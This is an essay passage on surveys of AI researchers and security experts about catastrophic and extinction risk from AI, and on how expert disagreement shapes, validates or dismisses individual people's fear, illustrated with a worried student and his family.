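Experts who disagree about the odds can still agree that governments should prepare. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and mention extinction as an extreme outcome if people lose control of AI. But they want governments to treat preparation as an urgent priority because so much is at stake.

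Other groups hold similar views. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. Most of the national security experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI.

AI researchers agreed less about whether to slow development. In a 2024 survey that asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any shift is unclear.

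Suppose two engineers inspect the roof of a school hall. One puts the chance that it will collapse this winter at 2% and the other at 20%, but both want the hall closed. Their assessments support a parent's worry about the roof, but not certainty that it will fall.

Marek, the illustration student, is closer to the second parent. He puts the chance of extinction from AI within thirty years at 70%. Only 26% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a chance of at least 25% to a broader outcome with no deadline, so few of them can share his view. His counsellor can truthfully tell him that many experts take the danger seriously and that most of them think it much less likely than he does, though they have no past cases to calculate the odds from.

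### Being ignored or dismissed

Even firm scientific agreement doesn't ensure that people listen. In the ten-country youth survey, 48% of those who talked to others about climate change said that people had ignored or dismissed them. The figure doesn't show how often this happened or why. An uncle who calls climate change a hoax is dismissive, but so is a friend who accepts the science and says "you worry too much". A father who changes the subject because he is frightened himself might also seem dismissive.

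Knowing more about the consensus might change the uncle's mind, but it wouldn't help with the friend or the father. The friend doubts that the distress is proportionate, and a survey of scientists can't settle that. The father may need someone to talk to as much as his daughter does.

Nobody appears to have tested whether expert agreement makes people more sympathetic to someone in distress. Researchers could describe to readers a woman who loses sleep over AI catastrophe. Half the readers, chosen at random, would learn that 51% of AI researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or more, and the other half that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Readers would then say how reasonable her fear is and what they would say to her. If the second group were much more likely to tell her to calm down, that would show that people's sympathy depends partly on which finding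 they have read.

### What disagreement does to fear and hope

Disagreement among experts makes it easy to dismiss someone who fears AI, because the listener can always quote an expert who isn't worried. The Wall Street Journal described the belief that AI will cause extinction as a fringe opinion, which could also be used to dismiss such fears. That description may be accurate for people who are sure of extinction, but about half of the surveyed researchers would agree with a frightened person who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance. Philosophers who think a real chance of serious harm is enough to justify fear would not call her unreasonable.

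Listeners may also distrust the people who give the warnings. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. A sceptical listener might hear this as an excuse, or as a way to advertise how powerful the technology is.

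Someone who is afraid of climate change can't reasonably hope that scientists are wrong about its cause, so their hope has to rest on what people do about it. Because experts disagree about AI, someone who is afraid of it can hope both that people will act and that the pessimists are mistaken. Many experts share the second hope. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones. But their optimism doesn't amount to reassurance, because 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

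The AI Impacts survey could reassure one person and frighten another. Marek might be relieved that most researchers think catastrophe is much less likely than he does. His grandmother, who had assumed AI was harmless, might be alarmed that half of them put the chance at one in ten or higher.
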